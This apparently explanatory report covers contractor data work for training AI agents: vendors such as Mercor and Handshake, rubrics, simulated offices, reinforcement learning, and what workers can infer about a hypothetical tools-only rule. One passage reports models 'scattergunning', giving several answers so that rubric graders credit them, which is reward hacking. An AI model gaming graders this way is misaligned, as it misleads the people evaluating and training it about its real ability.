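# What annotators and expert contractors can reveal about the training of AI agents

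## Why does training an AI agent involve outside workers?

Data work for AI is the paid production of material from which an AI model learns: tasks, example answers, and grades for the model's own answers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of this material from outside. The developer, known as the client, seldom hires the people who make it. Instead, it places an order with a vendor, a company that recruits contractors, pays them by the task or the hour, and sells what they produce. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake are among the best-known vendors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls such companies "labor middlemen". Some of their contractors are general annotators who tag video clips. Others are lawyers, chemists or bankers, recruited for their knowledge of their jobs.

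The work has changed along with the models. For years it meant labeling pictures and text, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data business. With chatbots, it came to include writing sample answers and grading the model's own. ChatGPT owed its fluency to thousands of people who did this, as Dzieza (2026) recounts in a feature for *The Verge* and *New York* magazine. Clients are now training agents, so they order whole tasks, simulated workplaces to do them in, and programs that check the result.

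### Agents, tools and a rule to separate them

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in software or the world, with little human direction. An AI tool does a bounded task when someone asks and leaves the next step to that person. For example, a program that drafts a reply to an angry customer is a tool, while one that reads the inbox every morning, looks up the orders, issues refunds and writes to the customers is an agent. The distinction isn't sharp, partly because a developer can use the same model for both.

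A tools-only rule is a proposed law or agreement that would allow AI tools and forbid autonomous general agents. No such rule is in force, and companies sell agents openly. An enforcer who inspected products would catch an agent on sale but miss one that a developer kept for its own use or was still training. A developer could also describe almost any model as a tool. So an enforcer would want evidence of what developers were training their models to do, and the people who write the training tasks see some of that directly.

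Outside workers mostly don't know what their tasks are for. Ernest, a former online tutor whom Dzieza interviewed, listened to minute-long clips of dialogue at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. He supposed that he was improving a chatbot's timing, but nobody had told him the purpose of the work. Someone in his position is an unwitting witness, a person who holds evidence of something without knowing what it is evidence of.

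Ernest's project was lawful, and so are the other projects that workers have described. We can only extrapolate from them to what a developer would do if agent training were forbidden, including whether it would still use outside vendors.

### How a score changes a model

Agents learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Suppose a developer wants a model that can check supplier invoices. The developer needs an environment, a simulated workplace or piece of software in which the model can act, receive a score and start again. This environment contains an accounting program, an inbox, a folder of purchase orders and forty invoices, three of which list the wrong price. The model is instructed to find the invoices that don't match their orders, put them on hold and tell the purchasing manager.

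The model opens the folder, reads a file, compares two prices, puts an invoice on hold, and so on until it stops. The recorded sequence of steps is called a trajectory. An automatic checker then inspects the accounting program and gives 2 points for each wrong invoice on hold and 2 more if the other thirty-seven were left alone. The message to the manager is harder to check automatically, so a person or another model scores it using a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. This rubric gives 1 point for naming the right suppliers and 1 for the right sums. A perfect attempt scores 10.

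The software resets the environment and the model tries again. The model's choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. Suppose four attempts score 10, 6, 6 and 2. In one common family of methods, the training software subtracts the average, 6, from each score, which leaves +4, 0, 0 and −4. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the steps in the first attempt slightly more probable and the steps in the last slightly less. Over many rounds and thousands of tasks, the model acquires the habits that good attempts have in common, such as opening the purchase order before judging the invoice.

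This arithmetic explains much of what developers buy. If all four attempts score 0, or all four score 10, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A useful task is therefore one that the model often fails but sometimes completes. Which tasks meet that description changes as the model improves, so last year's tasks lose their value. The scoring matters just as much. The attempt that scored 2 may have done nothing and still earned its points for leaving the good invoices alone. Writing checks that don't award unearned points takes some knowledge of the job.

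Programming is easy to check because code either compiles or doesn't. Dzieza gives this as the reason models could become competent at it through trial and error while remaining unreliable at much else. No such test exists for a good financial analysis, so AI companies have collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for one. Programmers also left a record of their work on the public internet. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article about Handshake, points out that a petroleum engineer who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide on a next step leaves almost no such record. AI developers have programmers on staff, but they are unlikely to have many petroleum engineers, police sergeants or rental-counter clerks, so vendors have reason to look for them.

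AI systems can do part of this work themselves. In May 2026 Handshake released Gandalf, an automatic grader that runs inside the same environment as the agent and chooses which files and tool results to inspect. In Handshake's own experiment, as reported by 虎嗅网, Gandalf's cheapest configuration cost about $42 and reached an F1 of 0.633, while the best rival method cost about $422 and reached 0.604. (F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) A grader with a score of 0.63 still makes many mistakes, and it needs criteria to grade against. Vendors also forbid their contractors to use chatbots for the work, because clients are paying for verified human expertise.

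### One order, from developer to contractor and back

A client typically places an order after finding that its agent fails at some task. In an example that 虎嗅网 draws from an interview with Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, the agent cannot handle some kind of oil-and-gas task, so Handshake looks for people who have done that job. Handshake has an advantage in finding them because it began as a job site for students and already knows the degrees and employers of many of the more than 30 million people in its network. Lord said that 89% of the previous month's experts came from that network.

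Handshake learns from the experts which files they open on a working day, which specialist programs they use and which steps require judgment. It rebuilds those programs and files as an environment. The next step is to add tasks, which should be too hard for the model now but learnable through training, and a standard for telling success from failure.

Each contractor receives a task specification, made up of the instructions, examples, grading rules and interface that tell them what to produce. It usually gives a codename in place of the client's name, and contractors work under a confidentiality agreement. The contractor completes a task, other contractors review it, and the vendor collects the results into a batch.

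Dzieza describes how a developer's response to an order of chemistry data affects the chemists producing it. Once they have produced enough for a batch, the vendor delivers it, and work stops while the developer sees how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or presses people to work faster. After the next batch, work stops again. The developer may now want only organic chemists, in which case the vendor takes everyone else off the project, or it may have enough data or prefer another vendor.

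Clients have also become pickier about the data they receive. 硅星人Pro describes developers that calculate the return on each purchase and run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a batch of data to see what the batch contributed. Some have blacklisted vendors whose data was messy.

Contractors experience this cycle as a series of unexplained stops. Katya, a marketing writer in Dzieza's feature, joined a Mercor project that paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. Removing a contractor from a project or platform, often without a stated reason, is called offboarding. The vendor may have little more to tell contractors, because developers give it little notice and sometimes don't yet know what data they need.

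### The kinds of work

Most contractor jobs come down to eight kinds of work, alone or in combination. The trade's names for them vary.

| Kind of work | What the contractor produces | Does it also serve ordinary chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rating | A judgment of which of two or more answers is better | Yes |
| Stumper | A request that makes the current model fail | Yes |
| Rubric | A checklist of criteria for scoring an answer or piece of work | Yes |
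| Golden output | The ideal answer to a request | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | An account of every step toward the golden output, in the voice of a model thinking to itself | Yes |
| Screen demonstration | A recording of a person doing a task on a computer, including clicks and typing | Seldom |
| Trajectory review | A judgment of the steps a model took and where it went wrong | Where the chatbot can search or use other software |
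| Simulated workplace | Files, mail, calendars and copies of programs in which a model can act | Seldom |

Katya's first project combined two of these, golden outputs and rubrics. Hundreds of people wrote requests that someone might make to a chatbot, then the ideal responses, then detailed checklists of what made them ideal, none of which requires an agent. Each task took several hours.

Stumpers are hard to write. One retail specialist told Dzieza about trying to stump a model by asking it for inventory dashboards, while her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A linguist had steadily submitted three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on whatever obscure language he chose. His project ended soon afterward.

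Mercor calls one way of making simulated workplaces "world-building." A team of, say, consultants or bankers receives email accounts, calendars and a chat application and plays the staff of an invented firm, in one case a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-center business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, including slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts. One worker described spending several 16-hour days on this work. A second team takes over the finished world, looks for requests that a model working inside it fails to complete, and writes new rubrics and golden answers for them. So a rubric may be written for a chatbot project or for an agent's simulated office, and its author may not have seen the office being built.

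Software engineers build the programs, which are the other half of such a world. Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune for this work in July 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice on.

Recordings of people at work fetch high prices. 硅星人Pro reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450) for a single item of data with a trace of what a user did, and around 10,000 yuan for a work scenario with the complete sequence of operations. Not all of the data comes from contractors. One founder in that report had accumulated records of his users' behavior while running an ordinary AI application, and an acquaintance at the developer DeepSeek advised him to stop making products and sell the data.

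### How many people, and at what pay

The vendors supply nearly all the figures on their workforce, and these figures count different things. Dzieza reported in March 2026 that, according to Mercor, around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the same number from a Mercor spokesperson in January 2026, but as the number of contractors Mercor hired during 2025, 80% of them in the United States. By November 2026 Foody was writing of more than five million experts, but that is the size of Mercor's network, and most of those people cannot be working on any given day. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 graduates probably also counts everyone in its network.

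Payments give a better idea of the scale. In January 2026 Mercor reported on its website that it paid experts about $2 million a day, at an average rate of $86 an hour. That implies about 23,000 paid hours a day, or five to six hours a week for each of 30,000 people. Yet Angelo reports that some contractors log ten hours a week and others forty or more. One explanation is that the $86 averages the rates of different jobs without weighting them by the number of workers, which would understate the hours if lower-paid jobs have more workers. Mercor's project for tagging Instagram videos paid $21 an hour and had about 5,000 people in its chat channel, and its successor paid $16.

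Payments have grown since. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which relays a report by The Information on a company financial document. That is about $2.3 million a day for contractors. Foody has said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. If contractors kept the same share, they were earning about $3.7 million a day by then. Lord says that Handshake's AI business went from nothing to about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, and that it had roughly $300 million of that left after paying its experts.

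Advertised pay ranges from about $10 an hour for some bilingual work at Mercor in January 2026 to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that October. Pay also varies widely by vendor. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally, compared adverts open to US residents on December 4, 2026. The median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at a smaller vendor, Volga Partners. Adverts show only starting pay, and nearly every Mercor worker whom Dzieza interviewed said that rates fell and demands rose as projects went on.

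Most of this money still comes from a handful of developers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models that chatbots and agents run on. Mercor expects that share to drop below a third by 2030 as it sells to start-ups and large corporations. It already lists Citi among its customers, so in a few years a contractor who helps to build a simulated office may well be working for a bank.

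## What can a worker infer from a task specification?

A task specification describes what a contractor should produce but usually not why. Some requirements are expensive, though, and a client has little reason to pay for them unless they serve its purpose. For example, a developer that wants a chatbot to write warmer emails doesn't need a working copy of an accounting program. So a contractor can look at the requirements and ask what sort of project would need them.

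The table shows what a contractor would probably see under each of four possible purposes. Chatbot tuning improves the answers a model gives in conversation. Tool-use training teaches a model to operate a few functions inside a product, such as looking up an order, when a user asks. In evaluation, the client scores a model on the tasks without training it on them. Long-running agent training teaches a model to complete many steps on its own. The table's entries are judgments based on published projects, not measured frequencies.

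| Feature | Chatbot tuning | Software use inside a product | Evaluation only | Training of a long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the task for the model | One answer or a short conversation | A few steps | Any | Dozens of steps |
| Software the model may operate | None, or search | One product's functions | Whatever the test concerns | Often several programs, with power to change records |
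| Files and accounts supplied | None, or an attachment | One product's records | Any, up to a whole simulated office | Folders, mail, chat and calendars, mostly irrelevant to any one task |
| Setting resets after an attempt | Nothing to reset | Often | Yes, if the model acts in it | Yes |
| Basis of the score | Quality of the prose | The right function call or record | Any | End state, finished file or final answer |
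| Current model must fail | Often | Often | Often | Often, but it must sometimes succeed |
| Recovery from errors earns credit | No | Seldom | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Software that can change records, an office full of files and mail, and a checker that inspects the end state are each strong evidence against chatbot tuning. A requirement that the model fail the task is very weak evidence, because clients ask for it in every kind of project. Evaluation is hard to distinguish from training because both need the same office and the same checks, so a contractor can often recognize agent work without knowing whether the client will use it to train an agent or to measure one.

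### Reading the features one by one

The software used in a task can help a worker infer what the model is being trained to do. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) describes an environment that the vendor Surge AI built around a fictional online shop for computer parts. It holds more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and support tickets, and gives the model 23 functions. Some only look things up, while others process a return or change the status of a ticket. A contractor who writes tasks for the functions that change records can rule out ordinary chatbot tuning, because a model that only holds conversations doesn't use such functions.

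Ruling out a product feature is harder, because this environment appears to be for a shop's support assistant. Surge used it for something broader. After training on 1,000 of the shop's tasks, an open model called GLM 4.6 completed 36.76% of a separate set of tasks, up from 25.37%. It also improved from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks include managing server clusters and grading coursework. Surge sells such environments, tested only one model, and didn't check whether training on a cruder shop would have worked as well. Still, the result shows a problem with enforcing a tools-only rule, because a developer could describe an order like this as work on a customer-service tool, and the contractors who filled it would have no grounds to disagree.

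A task that comes with many files and accounts suggests that the model is being trained as an agent, though a single spreadsheet proves little because ordinary chatbots also accept attachments. A mailbox full of other people's correspondence is stronger evidence, especially if the contractor has to hide something in it. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen et al., 2026) describes how Mercor revised APEX-Agents, its public benchmark of office work. Where a request was ambiguous, the company put the deciding information, such as a firm's usual way of doing a calculation, into emails, spreadsheets and other documents, where the model has to think of looking. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the firm's communications in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. A contractor who plants a clue like this in a colleague's email is writing a task that tests whether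 the model looks for information on its own, which is of little use for a model that works only from what the user has pasted in.

Contractors can easily misjudge the length of a task because they see their own hours and not the model's steps. Katya, the marketing writer in Dzieza's feature, needed several hours for each chatbot task. In the original APEX-Agents, by contrast, 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message in reply. One of them is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The agent has to find the valuation model and the annual accounts among the firm's files and take the right figure from each. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, whose averages ranged from 19 to 92 steps per task, and cut off any run that passed 250. Mehta and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of the agents in actual use took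 ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. So a step limit in the hundreds, if the contractor gets to see it, is a better sign of how long the task is for the agent than the length of the answer.

The model's own instructions can be even clearer. Every agent in the APEX-Agents tests was told in its prompt that it must attempt the task and couldn't ask for help or clarification. An AI tool leaves the next step to a person, but an agent with this prompt has to decide it alone. A contractor who runs a model inside the environment may see a prompt like this, but one who writes documents for the environment probably won't.

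Software is reset so that a task can be attempted repeatedly from the same starting point. Mehta and colleagues had the model try each training task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop. Vidgen and colleagues ran every benchmark task eight times per agent, with no training. A contractor who logs in and finds that yesterday's refunds have vanished can conclude that no real business depends on the records, and that somebody probably expects many attempts at the task. The contractor can't tell from the reset whether a model learns from those attempts, and the vendor may have reset the software just to have it clean for the next contractor.

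Scoring by end state is a strong sign that the model is supposed to act. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes 516 support tasks in which a run passes only if the final records match a reference copy. An agent that makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form fails. So a worker asked to supply the correct final contents of a database, field by field, is specifying an action and can ignore writing style.

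A worker can't tell from a rubric alone whether a project is training an agent or a chatbot, because many agent projects also use rubrics to score a written answer. In Surge's shop, another model checked the agent's final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. One criterion was that the response should identify that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card, which could also be a criterion for a chatbot's answer to a hobbyist. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on expert rubrics improved both instruction following and performance on agent tasks.

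A requirement that the model fail is an even weaker sign that a task is meant for training, at least in its simple form. Katya had to stump the model on her later chatbot project, but the experts who wrote tasks for the APEX-Agents benchmark also tried drafts on leading agents and revised them to make them harder. Training adds a lower limit on how often the model succeeds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, and several said that a model should complete a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task. A benchmark task can be one that the model never completes, provided that a person can do it.

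A specification with both limits is therefore one of the few signs of training, but contractors may never see the limits, because the vendor can run the 64 attempts itself after a task comes in. A contractor's own attempts are also a poor measure of the success rate. If the model completes a task 20% of the time, a contractor who runs the model three times will see three failures about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and may well believe that it can't do the task.

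Mistakes pile up over a long task, so credit for recovering from them suggests a long-running agent, but a developer can also train for recovery without grading it. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes training a small model on office tasks. The researchers wanted to encourage error recovery, but they scored only the finished work and didn't penalize failed steps along the way. A model that recovers tends to produce a better file, so the final score still rewards recovery. Contractors who grade the steps have much better evidence, because they have watched an agent work, and they hardly need the rest of the table. The vendor Invisible advertises in *Expert-built RL environments* that its experts annotate trajectories, and Surge thanks its workers for assessing trajectories and identifying patterns of failure.

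### World-building, with a published key

Mercor's world-building projects, such as the one about the invented mining company, are a good test case because Mercor has published a full account of a very similar process. The workers who described these projects to Dzieza could only guess who the customer was. The *APEX-Agents* paper explains how someone can use the files that such a team produces.

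According to Vidgen and colleagues, each world begins with a scenario that experts base on projects from their own careers. In one, consultants from the fictional NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a five-year international expansion for a client called PureLife Wellness. The experts take roles such as partner, associate or analyst, and one plays the customer. For five to ten days they send messages, do research and revise their spreadsheets and slide decks. The benchmark has 33 worlds, averaging 166 files each. In 22 of them, every company is invented. The other 11 put real companies into fictional scenarios, and two of those also include invented companies.

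Mercor then connects the files to nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and a program for running code. These give an agent 63 functions. Two of the banking worlds add financial databases with another 187 functions. Web search is off, so everything the agent needs must be in that world.

Experts write between 8 and 20 tasks for each world. They estimated that the average task would take a professional 1.82 hours. As a check, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70, and found minor problems in 10% of the tasks. Each task has a rubric of about four criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them. A judge model grades the answer and a log of what the agent changed. The judge isn't given the trajectory, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible approach that ends in a wrong number.

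The paper resembles the workers' accounts closely enough that a former participant could recognize the job in it. How much they could have worked out beforehand depends on which part of the job they did. Someone who spent a week as an associate at the mining company knew about the mailboxes, the calendar and the mass of documents, but hadn't necessarily seen a model, a task or a score. Realistic business files also have other uses, such as testing whether a chatbot can answer questions about long documents. The people who later tried to make a model fail inside the finished world had good evidence that the client was working on an agent, because they saw the model open files and use software, and they wrote the criteria for success.

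The contractors still couldn't tell whether their tasks would be used to test a model or train it, because Mercor makes both kinds in the same way. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for license, built by the same network of experts as the benchmark. The published benchmark has only 11 consulting worlds, but Dzieza's sources had seen references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", so most of the worlds the contractors built may have gone elsewhere.

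Tasks of this kind do train agents. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports an experiment that trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks from 50 worlds, none of which appear in the APEX-Agents benchmark. Before training, the model completed 3.8% of the benchmark's tasks at the first attempt. Training nearly doubled that rate, though it stayed below 8%. In one task, the model had to decide whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. The untrained model read a few documents, assumed that the payments matched each owner's stake, and wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly found the company in substantial compliance. The trained model looked up the relevant sections of the tax code, ran several short programs to check the payments, and found that one shareholder had received too much. It also went back when it noticed that it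 hadn't finished its own checklist.

Mercor and its partner Applied Compute got better results with about 2,000 tasks and the newer GLM 4.7. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model scored 26.6% in corporate law, the highest of any model at the time. It took 43 steps on average, compared with 72 for the untrained model, and ran code in 98% of its trajectories, compared with 19%. The data may not account for all of these differences, because Mercor ran the two models with different agent software, which can change how many steps a model takes.

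The latest of the three experiments is the most useful because Mercor released the training script and the resulting models. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training on 1,928 tasks that have "the same shape" as the public ones. Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, completed 27.29% of the benchmark after training, up from 16.11%. It kept most of this gain when Mercor replaced the office applications with a plain coding interface. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks unrelated to consulting or law. Its scores on two tests of difficult academic questions changed by no more than the margin of error. These results are what one would expect if the worlds mainly teach agency.

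Mercor sells this data, so it has an incentive to publish its successes, but Surge's shop gave a similar gain. For a contractor, the size of the gain matters less than the fact that one or two thousand such tasks, which a few hundred experts could write, are enough to make a large model noticeably better at working on its own.

### Project Stagecraft

Project Stagecraft is less clear. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) draws on dozens of pages of project documents and on accounts from contractors who worked on it. Between 3,000 and 4,000 freelancers had taken part through Handshake, for at least $50 an hour. Each invented a persona in their own occupation, such as a nurse practitioner, and gave that persona a context, goals, reference material and something to deliver. The nurse practitioner might have to deliver a ten-page review of the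 medical literature on a disease. In another example, a financial manager at a theater needs a spreadsheet for the weekly payroll of local musicians, based on an excerpt from their union agreement.

The instructions required contractors to write as though they were directing a colleague, without adding or removing detail to suit an AI. Every step toward the deliverable had to be digital, even for farmers and pilots. Handshake's guide describes the focus as "knowledge work, not manual labor". These rules suggest that the client wants a model that can take on an assignment and hand back finished work, rather than one that only makes pleasant conversation.

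Business Insider's account, however, lacks most of the decisive features in the table. It mentions no simulated mailbox, no software that resets and no automatic check of an end state. An ordinary chatbot could produce the theater's spreadsheet, which requires one attachment and the ability to write Excel files. The material would be just as useful for training an agent. A contractor on Stagecraft had reason to think that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do professional work, but no particular reason to think that it would work alone for long stretches.

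The breadth of the project is more informative than any single task. Contractors received a 439-row spreadsheet of jobs, ranging from soil scientists and sculptors to airfield operations specialists. Several titles, such as "Geoscientists, except Hydrologists and Geographers", follow the US government's classification of occupations, so whoever compiled the spreadsheet seems to have worked from it. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 occupations in the government's database and finds that 29 agent benchmarks give meaningful coverage to only 208 of them. If each row of the Stagecraft list was a separate occupation, OpenAI was gathering tasks for more than twice as many. That range makes it very unlikely that the tasks were meant for a narrow product feature. A pharmacist who saw only pharmacy tasks would have learned nothing about the project's breadth, so what a contractor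 can infer depends heavily on what they happen to receive.

Handshake's own documents leave it unclear whether the project was for training or evaluation. One guide says the data will help to "map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities". The project's training manual tells contractors that their work "directly shapes how models understand real professional tasks" and helps the models to learn. One contractor told Business Insider that everybody on the project knew they were "basically training AI to replace us", but the contractor could easily have got that impression from the manual.

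OpenAI had an evaluation program that needed similar material. In January 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* described records from OpenAI and Handshake about collecting real assignments from people's current and former workplaces. The apparent purpose was to measure how well humans do various tasks and compare AI models with them. OpenAI's public benchmark GDPval makes this kind of comparison. *RRSI* (2026) describes one way of running it, in which a panel of three AI judges compares the model's document with a human expert's and picks the better one. But a model can also be trained to imitate an expert's finished document, so a contractor who uploads one can't tell whether it will be used for evaluation or training.

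The number of contractors suggests that Stagecraft was used for more than testing agents. Mercor needed 256 experts to make the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents and all of their worlds. At the same rate, Stagecraft's 3,000 to 4,000 contractors would produce between 5,600 and 7,500 tasks, and possibly more, since they apparently didn't have to build worlds first. That would be a very large benchmark, though perhaps not absurd for one that covers hundreds of occupations. Together with the wording of the manual, this makes it more likely than not that Stagecraft was used at least partly for training.

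### What contractors learn about progress and timing

People paid to write stumpers are in effect running a small, continuous test of the client's model. The best example is the linguist whose accepted rubrics fell from three or four a week to one. He had done this work steadily for a year, and he told Dzieza that everyone else on the project had the same experience, so it is unlikely that he had just run out of ideas. If he drafted requests at a constant rate and the client accepted only those the model failed, the share of his drafts that the model failed had fallen to roughly a third of what it was.

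That gives a date, late 2025, and a field, obscure linguistics. It also hints at the cause, since better search or greater knowledge would explain equally well how the model found the right papers. He couldn't know whether his own rubrics had contributed or whether the client had merely connected a newer model.

Acceptance rates are a noisy measure, however, because the rules change too. Katya's third project at Mercor was almost the same as her first, except that she now had to stump the model in the time previously allowed for the rubric alone. Her output would have fallen even if the model had not changed. Changes to the software around a model can also be mistaken for improvements in the model itself. Before its training run in 2026, Mercor reviewed its agent's failures and found missing software packages, a slide-deck function that returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF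 reader that scrambled tables. After these and other fixes, the average score of a smaller Qwen model rose from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. A contractor trying to stump that model before and after the fixes would have noticed the difference and might reasonably have attributed it to training.

Contractors can compare their impressions with public benchmarks. In January 2026 the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks in APEX-Agents. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. A revision in September made the tasks clearer and raised scores overall, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the revision alone to explain. Experts who could defeat a leading agent with an ordinary merger model in late 2025 now need a considerably harder task.

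Changes in the instructions can reveal more than a model's failures do. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers where the task called for one, because the rubrics only checked whether the right answer was present. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning", and the revised benchmark gives no credit for a criterion on which a model hedges this way. Barber and Denain's interviewees named such exploitation of the grader as a leading concern, and one founder said that preventing it takes many rounds of changes. A contractor who returns to a project and finds a new rule against crediting multiple answers can make a fair guess about what some model has been doing. This requires comparing the old instructions with the new, so people who stay on a project for months can learn things that a newcomer can't.

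Pauses are part of the same cycle, and Mercor's account of its own training shows what may happen while a client tries out a batch. Its engineers first ran an untrained model over all the tasks and looked for faults in the environment. They then trained repeatedly on just 32 tasks to confirm that the model could learn them. Tasks graded by comparing files before and after the attempt were much harder to learn than those graded on the final answer. The engineers traced this to the grading software and replaced part of it. If a developer that orders tasks from a vendor found a similar problem, contractors could easily see a pause, followed by new instructions about how to name and save files.

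A contractor who sees work stop, then resume with narrower or harder requirements, has some evidence that the client tried the earlier batch on a model. If the client first asked for chemists of every kind and now asks only for organic chemists, that suggests the model is still weak in organic chemistry. A pause alone is weak evidence, because deals also fall through. A senior employee of a data company told Dzieza that developers sometimes shop around for a better deal and leave the vendor with a thousand trained people and no work for them. Fowler, a screenwriter whose first-person account Longreads excerpted, worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. All of them ended abruptly, but it would be rash to assume that each ended because a training run had finished.

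### What a specification can't show

Even a contractor with the complete specification can't always tell whether a task will be used for training or evaluation, because that may be decided later. Surge's experts wrote one pool of tasks for the computer shop, and Mehta and colleagues then randomly split 1,150 of them into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. An expert could have known the client, the model and every grading rule without knowing which set their task would end up in.

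General knowledge of the market is a better guide to whether a task is meant for training or for a benchmark than anything in the instructions. An employee of a start-up that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's estimate, but it makes training the better guess for a private order. Sellers often don't know how their environments are used either. One founder, asked whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for imitation, thought the question would be hard to answer.

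A tools-only rule might shift those odds. This is speculation, but a developer that had to prove its model was only a tool would want to test it on agent tasks and show that it failed, and an inspector would want to run the same tests. Contractors would then be building simulated offices to help enforce the rule, from specifications that might look exactly like those used to break it.

A worker can't infer the model's size from a task specification either. Mercor used the same tasks to train models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and both improved by 10 to 12 points. *Agent-R²* used broadly similar office tasks to train a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. A contractor who chats with the client's model can judge how clever it seems, but a well-trained small model may seem cleverer than a poorly trained large one. Not knowing the size matters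 if a rule sets different limits for models of different sizes.

Contractors also can't see how the client mixes their work with other data. A thousand office tasks might be all that a model trains on in one run, as in Mercor's experiments, or a small part of a collection that is mostly programming. The client can use a task for reinforcement learning, or it can pick out one successful trajectory and train another model to copy it. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the leaders tend to favor copying, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. Vendors sell some tasks to several developers, and charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights. A ready-made task may not have a buyer yet when the contractor writes it, so its purpose may still be undecided.

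A contractor can infer even less about whether or how anyone will deploy the agent. The developer could sell a model trained in a simulated law firm as an assistant that drafts a memo and waits for approval at every step, or it could run the model unattended on the company's internal work and never sell it. The tasks, rubrics and mailboxes would be the same in both cases. The developer may make this choice months after the last contractor has left the project, and can reverse it without ordering new data.

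## What do forums, job adverts and CVs give away?

Contractors do much of their talking in vendors' private chat channels. But vendors have to recruit in public, and contractors who are unpaid, confused or out of work often ask strangers online for help. Their adverts and posts unintentionally reveal some of the same details as a task specification, including the profession, the software and occasionally the scoring method.

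### Worker forums

Mindrift, a vendor that recruits "AI tutors" around the world, recommends Reddit as a place to discuss the work with others in its *A curated guide to the best Reddit communities for everything AI*. *Communicating Precarity Discursive Constructions of AI Data Training Labour on Reddit*, a University of Gothenburg study, sorted 30 Reddit threads by theme and found opaque platforms, uncertain income, emotional responses and "challenging epistemics". Workers shared their experiences and built explanations together, which the study calls "folk reconstruction".

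A contractor whose tasks stop can't tell whether the project has paused or only they have been dismissed, but twenty contractors who report the same thing on a forum on the same day can. Their explanation for the pause is much less reliable, because all twenty may lack the same information and repeat whichever guess sounds right.

Most research on worker forums predates agent training and concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people and companies post small paid tasks. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) describes more than sixty hours of reading on two forums. Workers discussed good tasks, scams, rejected work and daily earnings, but a great many threads were about television, computer games and names for children. Anyone looking for evidence of agent training would have to read through a lot of unrelated conversation.

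Searching by keyword is quicker. For *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2022) searched a Reddit forum with more than 80,000 members for "journalist" and "interview", after noticing that workers there resented requests from reporters. They collected 26 threads from six years, each with 3 to 89 comments, and coded every comment by hand without setting the categories beforehand. Only five accounts appeared in more than one thread, so a few frequent posters can't have produced the pattern.

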